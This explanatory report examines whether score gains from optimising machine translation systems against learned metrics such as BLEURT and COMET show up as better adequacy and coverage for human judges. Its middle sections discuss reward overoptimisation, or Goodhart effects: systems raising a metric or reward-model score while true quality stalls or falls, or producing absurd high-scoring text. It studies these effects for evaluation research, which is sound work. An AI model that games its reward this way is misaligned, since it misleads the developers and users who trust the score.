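# Do gains in a learned metric under optimisation match what human judges see? Testing adequacy and coverage

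## Learned metrics, reward optimisation and the question for human judges

Developers of machine translation and summarisation systems need to know whether a new version writes better text than the last. Human judges give the most trustworthy answer, but they are slow and expensive, so for daily work developers rely on automatic metrics, programs that score each output. Many of the metrics now used for translation are learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings to approximate the score a human rater would give.

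A developer can also use such a metric to train the system towards high scores or to select only its high-scoring outputs. The score then usually rises, but translation researchers have had reason since at least 2016 to doubt that readers get a better text.

### From counting words to predicting ratings

The older kind of metric compares words. BLEU, as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it, measures how close an output comes to one or more references, which are human translations of the same source. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, the program counts how many of the output's sequences also occur in a reference. It clips each count, so that an output cannot earn credit by repeating a word more often than any reference does. Dividing by the number of sequences in the output gives four precisions, p₁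 to p₄, and the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is less than the reference length r. The formula does not account for meaning, so a correct synonym that is absent from the reference lowers the score as much as a wrong word in the same place.

BLEURT, a learned metric from Google, replaces the counting with a prediction. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, built it in three stages. They started from BERT, a language model that had learned general patterns of language by filling in masked words. Human ratings are scarce, so they next trained the model on synthetic data. They took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia (a segment is the unit that a metric scores, usually a sentence) and altered them automatically by masking words and letting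 BERT fill the gaps, translating sentences into another language and back, and dropping words at random. This gave about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered version. For each pair, the model learned to predict nine signals, including the BLEU score, the probability that one sentence is a back-translation of the other, and whether one sentence entails or contradicts the other. They dropped words to prepare the metric for truncated outputs, one way a translation can lose content.

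BLEURT's training used human ratings only in the last stage. They came from WMT, the annual machine translation conference, whose organisers collect human scores for the competing systems. BERT turns the reference and the output together into a vector v, and one further layer turns v into a predicted rating, ŷ = Wv + b. Training adjusts W, b and BERT's own parameters to minimise the average of (y − ŷ)², where y is the human rating. For the 2017 test, this stage used only 5,360 rated examples. On that test, BLEURT's average agreement with the human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical ordering, 0 for no relation), was 0.625, against 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU. On the noisier 2019 data, the figures were 0.338 and 0.227.

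A learned metric depends on the human ratings used to train it. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced a learned metric that takes the source text as input alongside the output and the reference. They trained separate versions on three kinds of human judgement, so "quality" means something slightly different in each. The first version used WMT's adequacy scores, the second used the amount of editing a person needed to repair each translation, and the third used MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which trained annotators mark each error with a type and a severity.

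In quality estimation (QE), a learned metric scores a translation against the source text alone, without a reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes the QE version of COMET as the same design without the reference as input. This matters for optimisation because no reference is available when a system translates a new text.

The human ratings are themselves noisy. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) cites agreement between annotators of only about 0.2 to 0.45 on Kendall's tau, even in high-quality MQM data. Tan and Monz therefore trained their metric on which of two translations raters scored higher, instead of on the absolute scores. With either kind of training, the metric's score is an estimate of what raters would say and has errors of its own.

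### Two ways to optimise for a metric

Suppose a system generates three candidate translations of the German sentence "Der Zug nach Bonn fährt heute wegen des Sturms nicht". All the numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Metric score | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Bonn does not drive today because of the storm. | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
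| The train to Bonn is not running today because of the storm. | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The train to Bonn is not running today. | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

By default, the system outputs its most probable candidate, which is the clumsy first one. In **metric-based selection**, the developer scores all three candidates with a metric and keeps the second, which scores 0.85. This doesn't change the system's probabilities, so the developer must generate and score candidates again for the next sentence.

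Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a common form of selection, requires neither a reference nor a QE metric. It compares each candidate with the others, which it uses in place of references, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. If the metric gives a similarity of 0.80 for the first and second candidates, 0.75 for the second and third, and 0.55 for the first and third, MBR decoding keeps the second, which has the highest average (0.775).

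**Reward optimisation** changes the system itself. The developer treats the metric score r as a reward and adjusts the system's parameters θ to raise the expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ p(Y | X; θ) · r(Y),

where X is the source, Y runs over possible translations, and p is the probability that the system assigns to each. Before training, the expected reward in the example is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.725. Reinforcement learning, the usual method, samples translations, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. With the probabilities in the last column the expected reward is 0.795. The system now outputs the second candidate unaided, and the change in its parameters also affects how it translates other sentences.

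Both methods are in current use. The Google Translate Research Team (2026) combined them in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*. The team generated 128 translations of each source sentence with a larger model, used a QE version of the learned metric MetricX to select the best as training examples, and later ran reinforcement learning with a mix of rewards that included the same metric. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses selection alone, applying a QE metric to choose among candidates without changing the models that produce them.

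Both methods rely on the score alone as a measure of quality. A metric that rewards fluent wording and does not penalise the omission of the storm might give the third candidate 0.90 instead of 0.60. Selection would then keep the third candidate, and reward optimisation would shift probability towards it. The score of the chosen output would rise from 0.70 to 0.90, but the passenger would no longer learn why the train is not running.

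### Google's 2016 system

This became a practical worry with BLEU, before BLEURT or COMET existed. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained their system in the standard way, to make the human translations in its training data as probable as possible. They then refined it by reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a similar metric, which they called GLEU, as the reward. GLEU is the number of matching sequences of one to four words, divided by the total number of such sequences in the output or the reference, whichever total is larger. They kept a small weight on the original training objective for stability, and stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer improved.

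On English to French, refinement raised the average BLEU of eight models from 38.95 to 39.92. It raised the BLEU of an ensemble, which pools the eight models' predictions, from 40.35 to 41.16. On English to German, BLEU on the test set did not improve (24.67 before, 24.60 after).

Wu and colleagues then asked human raters to score four French translations of each of 500 English sentences on a scale from 0 ("completely nonsense translation") to 6 (a perfect one).

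| English to French | BLEU | Mean human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before refinement | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after refinement | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The raters saw no improvement. Wu and colleagues suggested that the sample was small, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for raters to notice, or that BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Because of this uncertainty, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

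Between the phrase-based system and the unrefined neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human score by 0.59. At that rate, the further 0.81 BLEU from refinement should have raised the human score by about 0.14, but the measured change was −0.02. There is no strong reason to expect a constant rate, and a gain of that size could have gone undetected with 500 sentences and no reported margin of error. The result therefore doesn't show that refinement brought no improvement, only that the evaluation didn't find one.

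The rating scale also could not show which aspect of a translation had changed. A translation earned 4 if it kept most of the meaning but might have grammar mistakes, and 2 if it missed significant parts, so wrong meaning, missing content and bad grammar all affected a single score. Another result hints that content was involved. The system's search procedure adjusted for length and for how fully an output covered the source. On the development set, these adjustments raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 before refinement, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 after it. Wu and colleagues thought this was because the refined models had already learned to attend to the whole source sentence. If so, refinement may have improved coverage, but the raters did not score coverage separately.

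### The case for a reward trained on human ratings

One natural reading of the Google result was that BLEU was the wrong target. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) started from that reading in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*. They tuned translation models on BLEURT and asked human judges about the outcome. They gave two reasons to expect a learned metric to work better.

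First, when a phrase has no match in the reference, BLEU does not distinguish a harmless paraphrase from a mistake that reverses the sentence's meaning, so it gives a system in training little useful guidance. A learned metric can score the paraphrase higher, and its score changes more gradually from one candidate to the next. Second, people weigh meaning, fluency and completeness together when they rate a translation. A developer who rewarded each separately would have to find the weights by trial with human annotators, whereas a metric trained on overall human ratings may already combine them in roughly the right proportions.

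Shu and colleagues also warned that a system under training might raise its score by finding meaningless word sequences rather than by improving the translations in ways that matter to readers.

### Why agreement over existing systems is not enough

A metric can correlate well with human ratings and still rise under optimisation without any improvement that people can see, as happened with BLEU. Papineni and colleagues had 20 people judge translations of 50 Chinese sentences by three machine systems and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the judgements was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual ones. The five translators ranged from early machine systems to human experts, so they were easy to rank, which would raise any metric's correlation. Still, the agreement was real, and it appears in Google's results too, where the neural system scored higher than the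 phrase-based one on BLEU and with human raters. But optimising for a BLEU-like score raised BLEU without a visible gain in human ratings.

A correlation study scores translations from systems that their developers built without regard to the metric under study. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) write this case as M(x, h(x), r), where metric M scores a system's output h(x) given the source x and the reference r. After optimisation the expression becomes M(x, h(x; M′), r), where M′ is the same metric or a related one. The output now depends on the metric that scores it, so the correlation study describes a different population of texts. Pombal and colleagues call this metric interference, and the term covers both selection and training. In one of their English-to-Chinese tests, MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point. Based on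 similar differences between ordinary systems, people should prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90 per cent of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high when COMET has chosen the outputs.

A learned metric can also become less reliable as its training data age. Sellam and colleagues examined this by training BLEURT on poorly rated translations and testing it on well rated ones. Without the synthetic warm-up stage, a moderate mismatch lowered BLEURT's agreement with human ratings below that of sentence-level BLEU. With the warm-up, it fell below the simpler metrics only in the most extreme condition. Optimisation can create a similar mismatch, since it moves a system towards outputs unlike those that the metric's human raters saw.

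So the evidence has to come from people looking at the optimised outputs themselves. Suppose that optimising a system for a learned metric raises its average score by a known amount on a set of source texts. Do human judges who compare the system's outputs for those texts before and after optimisation find better adequacy (the meaning is conveyed more accurately), better coverage (more of the source's content is kept), both, or neither?

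## Why a gain in the metric can exceed the gain humans see

A metric's score can rise more than human ratings for three reasons. First, the metric makes random errors, and optimisation favours outputs whose errors happen to raise the score. Second, optimisation produces texts unlike the metric's training data, and on these texts the errors may be larger and no longer random. Third, the metric combines adequacy, coverage and fluency into one number, which can rise while one of them falls.

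### Noise

The effect of noise is easiest to work out for metric-based selection. In the simplest form, which *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) writes as ŷ = arg max f(y), the developer keeps the candidate translation with the highest metric score f. Outside translation, researchers call this best-of-n sampling.

Let M be a candidate's metric score and Q the rating people would give it. Standardise both, so that across the possible candidates for one source each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If M and Q are jointly normal with correlation r, then

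Q = r · M + √(1 − r²) · e,

where e is a standard normal variable, independent of M, that stands for everything about quality the metric misses. Now let the system generate n independent candidates and keep the one with the highest M. Its expected score is c(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The choice depends on M alone, so e still averages zero in the chosen candidate, and the expected quality is

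E[Q] = r · c(n).

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the same result for quality on any scale. If quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chosen candidate's expected quality is μ + rσ · c(n). For ten candidates, c(n) is about 1.54, so with r = 0.4, selection raises the metric by 1.54 standard deviations on average and human-judged quality by 0.62.

| Candidates (n) | Gain in metric, c(n) | Gain in quality, r = 0.4 | Gain in quality, r = 0.1 |
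|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 0.32 |

The human gain is positive in every row, but the gap between it and the metric gain widens as n grows. Here r is the correlation among candidates for the same source from the same system. Published correlations often pool outputs from many systems and sources, so they probably overstate r, which is why the table includes a column for r = 0.1.

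The gap also depends on the units, so suppose the metric uses the raters' own scale and equals human-judged quality plus independent noise. A correlation of 0.4 then means that quality accounts for 0.4², or 16 per cent, of the variance in scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement for this kind of selection as (1 − h²) · σ · c(n), where h² is that share and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With h² = 0.16, noise accounts for 84 per cent of the measured gain.

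A metric like BLEURT should do better than this, because its developers trained it to minimise squared error. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating of all texts that the metric represents identically. If the metric made such predictions, its gain would match the expected human gain on the raters' scale. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat, at least in principle, because Bayes' rule can correct for known noise. But the correction holds only for texts like those in the training data.

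The derivation also assumes normal errors, and the result can change if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports simulations of best-of-n with n up to 65,536. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) The true value of the chosen item kept rising with n when errors were normal. When they were heavy-tailed, it could peak and then decline, and with the heaviest tails it never rose much above zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that with heavy-tailed errors, even a correlation of 0.99 does not justify selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent. Keeping the best of ten candidates is already stricter than that. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. A translation metric that is usually accurate but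 occasionally gives nonsense a very high score would have heavy-tailed errors.

### Shift

The noise model treats r as a constant, but r can fall as optimisation changes the texts. *Embedded Agency* compares the resulting failure to extrapolating beyond the data. Suppose longer answers were always better in a metric's training data. The metric will then give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation will keep lengthening the answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

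In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gap develops as optimisation gets stronger, using language models that answer written instructions. The metric is a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so **their "true" score came from another model instead of people**. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised against the smaller models, and recorded how the gold score changed.

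They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the system had moved from its starting point:

d = √KL, with KL = Σ p_after(Y) · ln(p_after(Y) / p_before(Y)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when training has changed no probabilities. For the three translations of the Bonn sentence in the previous section, KL is 0.34 and d is 0.58. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives a d of 1.18 for 10 candidates and 2.43 for 1,000.

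Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score, R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. The best-of-n and reinforcement learning curves both rise, flatten and then fall, while the score from the optimised reward model keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it at up to 60,000 candidates.

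Normally distributed noise alone would give an almost straight line, because c(n) and d both grow roughly as the square root of ln n. So Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the initial slope α to noise and most of the downward bend β to shift. In terms of the noise model, r is positive at the start, zero at the peak and negative beyond it.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved the system much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same effect, so the distance d is not a sound basis for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against reward-model score instead, the two methods looked similar, though gold score peaked higher with reinforcement learning. Penalising the system for moving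 away from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold score in these experiments comes from a model, so it can differ from human judgement. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, a small reward model selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, which raised the reward model's own score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 it selected an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions do not follow the average curve. But few people would rate the pothole above the sponge, as the gold model did. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the experiment cannot capture any difference between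 the gold labels and what people actually want.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and examined how the amount of training data affects the peak. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gain that any amount of selection could reach grew roughly as √(ln m), where m is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln m), 500 times as much data would increase it by a factor of only 1.4 over that range. If translation metrics behave similarly, even a large increase in human ratings will delay over-optimisation only slightly.

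Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work. Neither team studied translation, so the general shape of the curves is a better guide than the numbers. Researchers have drawn a similar curve for summaries with human raters. At the far end of such a curve, a system can produce absurd text that scores highly, which Pombal and colleagues note has happened with BLEURT.

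### Weighting

Noise and shift both concern how well the metric predicts overall quality. A third problem is that overall quality has several parts, which the metric and readers can weight differently. In the invented example below, the metric weights fluency at 0.5, adequacy at 0.3 and coverage at 0.2, while readers weight them at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

| | Before optimisation | After optimisation | Change |
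|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| Adequacy | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Coverage | 85 | 75 | −10 |
| Metric score | 76 | 84 | +8 |
| Readers' overall rating | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The metric rises by 8 points, readers see no overall change, and the translations leave out more of the source. This example has no random error, so averaging over more sentences would not help. Correct weights wouldn't prevent the loss of coverage either. If fluency had risen to 95, the readers' own rating would have gone up by one point, and coverage would still have fallen by 10.

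A metric can learn to weight aspects of translation quality wrongly even from good data. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy and fluency rise together across a corpus but trade off among translations of the same source segment. Such a reversal between a whole population and the groups within it is called Simpson's paradox. A plausible reason is that translations of easy sentences tend to be both more accurate and more fluent than translations of hard ones. A metric trained on a whole corpus can then predict ratings fairly well by treating fluency as a sign of accuracy. But selection and reinforcement learning compare translations of a single source, where the more fluent one may be less accurate. This weakens Shu and colleagues' argument that a metric trained on overall ratings would combine the different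 aspects in about the right proportions.

### The same score for different quality

Translation researchers have direct evidence that a metric score does not have a fixed meaning in human terms. von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, studied XCOMET, a successor to COMET, on 15 systems that translated from Chinese to English at WMT in 2023. XCOMET agreed with human ratings better than any other metric there, with a correlation of 0.65 on single segments. Yet an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the system that people rated best and −10.2 for the one they rated worst. (These are MQM scores, where 0 means no errors.)

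To measure the effect in general, von Däniken and colleagues fitted a curve f_k for each system k, which gives the average human score at each metric score. They fitted another curve, f_G, to all systems together. Anyone who ranks systems by their average metric score assumes that all these curves coincide. The expected deviation,

ED(k) = average of f_G(m) − average of f_k(m),

taken over the metric scores m of system k's outputs, is positive when the metric overrates the system. It ranged from −0.82 to +2.00, a spread of 2.82 points, when the systems' average human scores spanned only 4.47. The worst system moved up from fifteenth place to twelfth. Other metrics had spreads from 1.58 to 4.61. Chance doesn't explain these figures, because when von Däniken and colleagues split one system's ratings at random and treated the halves as different systems, the spread never exceeded 1.14 on this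 language pair. For English to German, the distinction was less clear.

Ordinary noise probably explains part of the pattern. A noisy metric tends to underrate good systems and overrate bad ones. The deviations mostly fit this, since XCOMET underrated the two best systems, and the three it overrated most were the three worst.

A system before optimisation and the same system after it can have different curves too. The human gain is then

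average of f_after(m_after) − average of f_before(m_before),

and a developer who uses one curve for both will get it wrong. Suppose that the old curve translates the metric's rise into a gain of 1.0 human points, but the new curve lies 1.2 points lower throughout. Human raters will then find a loss of 0.2. The systems that von Däniken and colleagues compared came from different developers, so their study does not show how far optimisation moves the curve, though Pombal and colleagues found such a distortion under MBR decoding, against human scores as well as other metrics.

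### What human raters should see in each case

Each cause predicts a different result when people compare outputs from before and after optimisation.

| | Overall human rating | Adequacy, coverage and fluency rated separately | Stronger optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rises, by less than the metric | No systematic trade-off between them | Human gain continues to grow, ever more slowly |
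| Shift | Rises at first, then stalls or falls | Any of them may fall, depending on the metric's errors | Human curve turns down while the metric rises |
| Weighting | May rise, stay flat or fall | One improves while another gets worse | The trade-off grows |

A finding of "no difference" is consistent with all three rows. Noise may have reduced the gain below what the study could detect, the system may have passed its peak, or better fluency may have cancelled out lost coverage. Google's 2016 result is ambiguous in this way because Wu and colleagues tested one strength of optimisation with one overall rating.

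The causes can also act together, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. A commenter on *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the online post about Gao and colleagues' experiments, doubted that such effects separate neatly. A member of the team replied that simple noise can be separated but the rest is "a bit blurry".

A low correlation between the metric and human ratings on optimised outputs does not necessarily mean that optimisation has done harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) describes a "benign" case with normally distributed errors, in which true quality keeps rising even as its correlation with the metric falls towards zero among the highest-scoring items. The correlation falls because the outputs left after selection have similar scores, and most of the differences between them are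 noise.

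## What adequacy and coverage ask a human judge to decide

Evaluations use "adequacy" for at least three judgements. Some judges decide how much of the meaning the translation preserves, some decide whether it contains anything that does not belong, and some give a single verdict on both. Optimisation can improve a system on one of these and harm it on another, so a claim that adequacy improved is hard to interpret without the wording the judges saw.

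### Adequacy as completeness

The main procedure for judging adequacy comes from evaluations that ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran in the early 1990s. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explain that the 1992 round used panels of professional translators. Recruiting enough of them for a week or more was hard, and getting them to agree was even harder. ARPA therefore switched to judges who knew only English and gave them a professional translation in place of the source.

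White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, describe the task in the 1993 round. The organisers divided the professional translation into bracketed fragments, mostly of 5 to 20 words, and printed it beside the output. For each fragment, the judge looked for the same meaning in the output and gave a rating from 1 (absent or almost incomprehensible) to 5 (completely represented). By 1994, the score for a passage was

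Adequacy = (sum of (rating − 1)/4 over all fragments) / (number of fragments).

If a passage has four fragments with ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 1, its adequacy is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. This first version of adequacy in effect measured completeness. The missing fragment, rated 1, lowers the score by 0.25, but an invented sentence does not lower it directly, because no fragment of the professional translation corresponds to it.

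The five-point scale that followed kept this meaning but dropped the fragments. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which produces language data for research, set it out in its *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002). Judges compared a whole segment with a reference and decided how much of the reference's meaning it expressed: all, most, much, little or none. They rated fluency first, before seeing the reference, and had about 30 seconds per segment for both ratings. Here too, a translation could express "all" of the meaning and add something of its own.

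In their 2021 test of BLEURT as a reward, Shu and colleagues used different categories. Their questionnaire defined coverage as how much of the source's information the translation retains, and relevance as whether the translation keeps to the source or introduces unrelated meaning. It illustrated both with a German sentence that means "But there was also approval of the idea of a further lockdown". The translation "There was an approval of a lockdown" has perfect relevance but incomplete coverage, because it omits "further". "The congress approved a lockdown" has poor relevance, because the source mentions no congress, and poor coverage, because it also omits "further".

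Shu and colleagues reported the relevance votes as "adequacy" and cited White and colleagues for the criterion. But ARPA's definition of adequacy is much closer to what Shu and colleagues called coverage. A reader who knows only ARPA's definition would take their adequacy result as evidence about missing content, when workers were instructed to look for added content.

### Recall and precision

The two criteria correspond to recall and precision, which are standard measures of how well a search finds what it should. If a judge divides the source and the output into small units of meaning, then

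- recall = source units that the output conveys / all source units
- precision = output units that the source supports / all output units

Coverage corresponds to recall and relevance to precision. The German sentence from the first section, "Der Zug nach Bonn fährt heute wegen des Sturms nicht", contains four units of information: the train is bound for Bonn, it is not running, this applies today, and the reason is the storm.

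| Output | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A: The train to Bonn is not running today. | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| B: The train to Bonn is not running today because of the storm, and tickets are refundable. | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| C: The train to Bonn is not running today because of a strike. | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

B scores higher on coverage and A scores higher on relevance. B would be more adequate under ARPA's definition, and A would be under the 2021 definition. A judge who weighs coverage and relevance equally might use their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.89 for B and 0.86 for A. But F1 treats every unit as equally important, and a passenger who asks for a refund that doesn't exist may well think the false refund matters more than the other units.

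The mistranslation in output C lowers both coverage and relevance because it replaces the true reason with a false one. The two measures are therefore not independent. A system that makes fewer mistranslations will improve on both, even if it leaves out and adds as much as before.

Judges may also blur the distinction. The rating page in the 2021 questionnaire described coverage as "retaining original meaning" and relevance as "more precise". A worker who had forgotten the longer instructions could easily have thought both meant choosing the more accurate translation.

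### Which formats preserve a coverage result

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs for the same source and chooses the better one, or neither. This gives a coverage result only if the judge answers a separate question about coverage, as in the 2021 questionnaire. Even then, the votes show how often one system retained more content than the other, but not how much more.

More recent pairwise data often lack that question. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons of translations into Chinese, with 1,600 pairs each from English and Russian. Three annotators compared each pair on faithfulness, fluency, consistency of style and overall quality. They agreed well on faithfulness, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 for English and 0.81 for Russian, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But faithfulness here means that the translation has no omissions, distortions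 or invented content, so the labels would not show whether a system had won by inventing less while omitting more.

In direct assessment, a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100. WMT made this its official method in 2017, with a focus on adequacy (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*). Because some raters are stricter than others, WMT also publishes a standardised score, which is the rating minus the rater's average, divided by the rater's standard deviation. Neither score measures coverage separately. A fall from 85 to 78 could come from a lost clause, a wrong verb or an invented name.

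MQM retains much more information. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, an annotator highlights each error in a segment, up to the five most severe, and gives it a category and a severity. The category "accuracy" has separate types for omission, addition and mistranslation. Each error then adds penalty points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
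| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |
| Segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated systems well while keeping their ranking stable. In the example above, A has one omission and B has one addition. If both errors are major, the outputs tie at 5 points each. If the annotator considers the missing storm minor, A wins with 1 point to B's 5.

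Totalling the points for omissions alone gives a result for coverage, and totalling those for additions gives one for relevance. Freitag and colleagues published this breakdown for translations from WMT 2020. The table gives the average points per segment.

| | English to German, human | English to German, machine | Chinese to English, human | Chinese to English, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.296 | 1.285 | 1.687 | 3.218 |
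| Omission | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0.646 | 0.505 |
| Addition | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| All errors | 0.829 | 2.408 | 3.525 | 5.327 |

Omissions contribute so little to the overall MQM score that researchers need the breakdown by error type to assess coverage. If optimisation doubled the omission points of the English-to-German systems, a drop of about 7 per cent in mistranslation points would leave the overall score unchanged.

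The breakdown can miss omissions. Judges can mark at most five errors per segment, so a minor omission in a bad segment may go unrecorded, and a garbled segment gets 25 points with no record of what it left out. A marked omission also does not always mean a worse translator. In Chinese-to-English translation, the human versions had more omission points than the machine ones, and Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators sometimes trade accuracy for fluency.

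ESA (Error Span Annotation) is a lighter method in which annotators mark error spans with a severity and then give an overall score. They do not record the type of error, so the data do not distinguish an invented phrase from a mistranslated one. Omitted content has no span in the output to highlight, so the annotations capture coverage only if the interface gives annotators a separate way to mark missing content.

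For summaries, judges can count atomic content units, which are short statements of a single fact. An annotator lists the units in a reference summary, and judges mark each one as present or absent in the output. The share marked present is recall, which gives the coverage score directly. The method is close to ARPA's rating of fragments, but it uses a yes or no instead of a five-point scale. It also doesn't detect invented content. To measure precision, someone would have to divide the output into units too and check each against the source document. The list also fixes which content counts as important, so a summary that keeps different but equally useful facts will score poorly.

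### Adequacy and fluency in one total

An overall MQM score combines errors of meaning with errors of fluency, and this affects which metric a developer chooses to optimise. Researchers usually compare metrics by checking how closely each one's ranking of a set of systems matches the human ranking. If the systems differ mainly in adequacy, the human ranking will mostly follow adequacy, and a metric that is sensitive to adequacy will look best. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure this tendency as

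β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²),

where σ_a² is the variance of the systems' adequacy penalties and σ_f² is the variance of their fluency penalties. For three systems with adequacy penalties of 1, 3 and 5 and fluency penalties of 1, 1.5 and 2, β is 0.94, so adequacy largely determines the ranking.

Shayegh and Kazemi varied β by giving some systems more weight than others, and compared versions of the learned metrics MetricX and XCOMET at each value. The order of the metrics changed with β on Chinese-to-English data from 2023, but stayed largely the same on English-to-German data from 2024. They chose these two datasets to illustrate the two possibilities, so the comparison does not show which is more common. Still, a metric's reputation can depend partly on which systems entered that year's competition, and a developer who optimises for the top metric inherits the emphasis those systems gave the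 ranking. The adequacy penalty also groups omissions with other errors of meaning, so a high β does not mean that the ranking reflects coverage.

### What the judge reads

In the 2021 questionnaire, workers saw the Russian, German or Japanese source but were told they did not need to understand it. They were to judge the output against the reference, which the rating page introduced as "a perfect translation". Their scores therefore measure agreement with the reference. BLEURT also compares the output with a reference and doesn't use the source. If reward optimisation makes a system imitate how references are written, the metric and the judges may both score it higher even where the reference departs from the source.

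References depart from their sources fairly often. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the MQM annotations of human references in WMT campaigns from 2022 to 2024. Depending on the language pair, annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of reference segments. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Every set of references contained some added content. A judge who relies on the reference may think a faithful output is incomplete because the reference added a phrase, or think a complete output contains invented content because the reference omitted one. Reference errors can therefore distort coverage and relevance in opposite directions.

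*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) argues that even a flawless reference can mislead. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could belong to either man. The translator who writes the reference may have to choose one, and a judge who sees only that reference would penalise an output that keeps the ambiguity or chooses the other. The paper concludes that adequacy judgements should rest on the source, with the reference only as supporting evidence.

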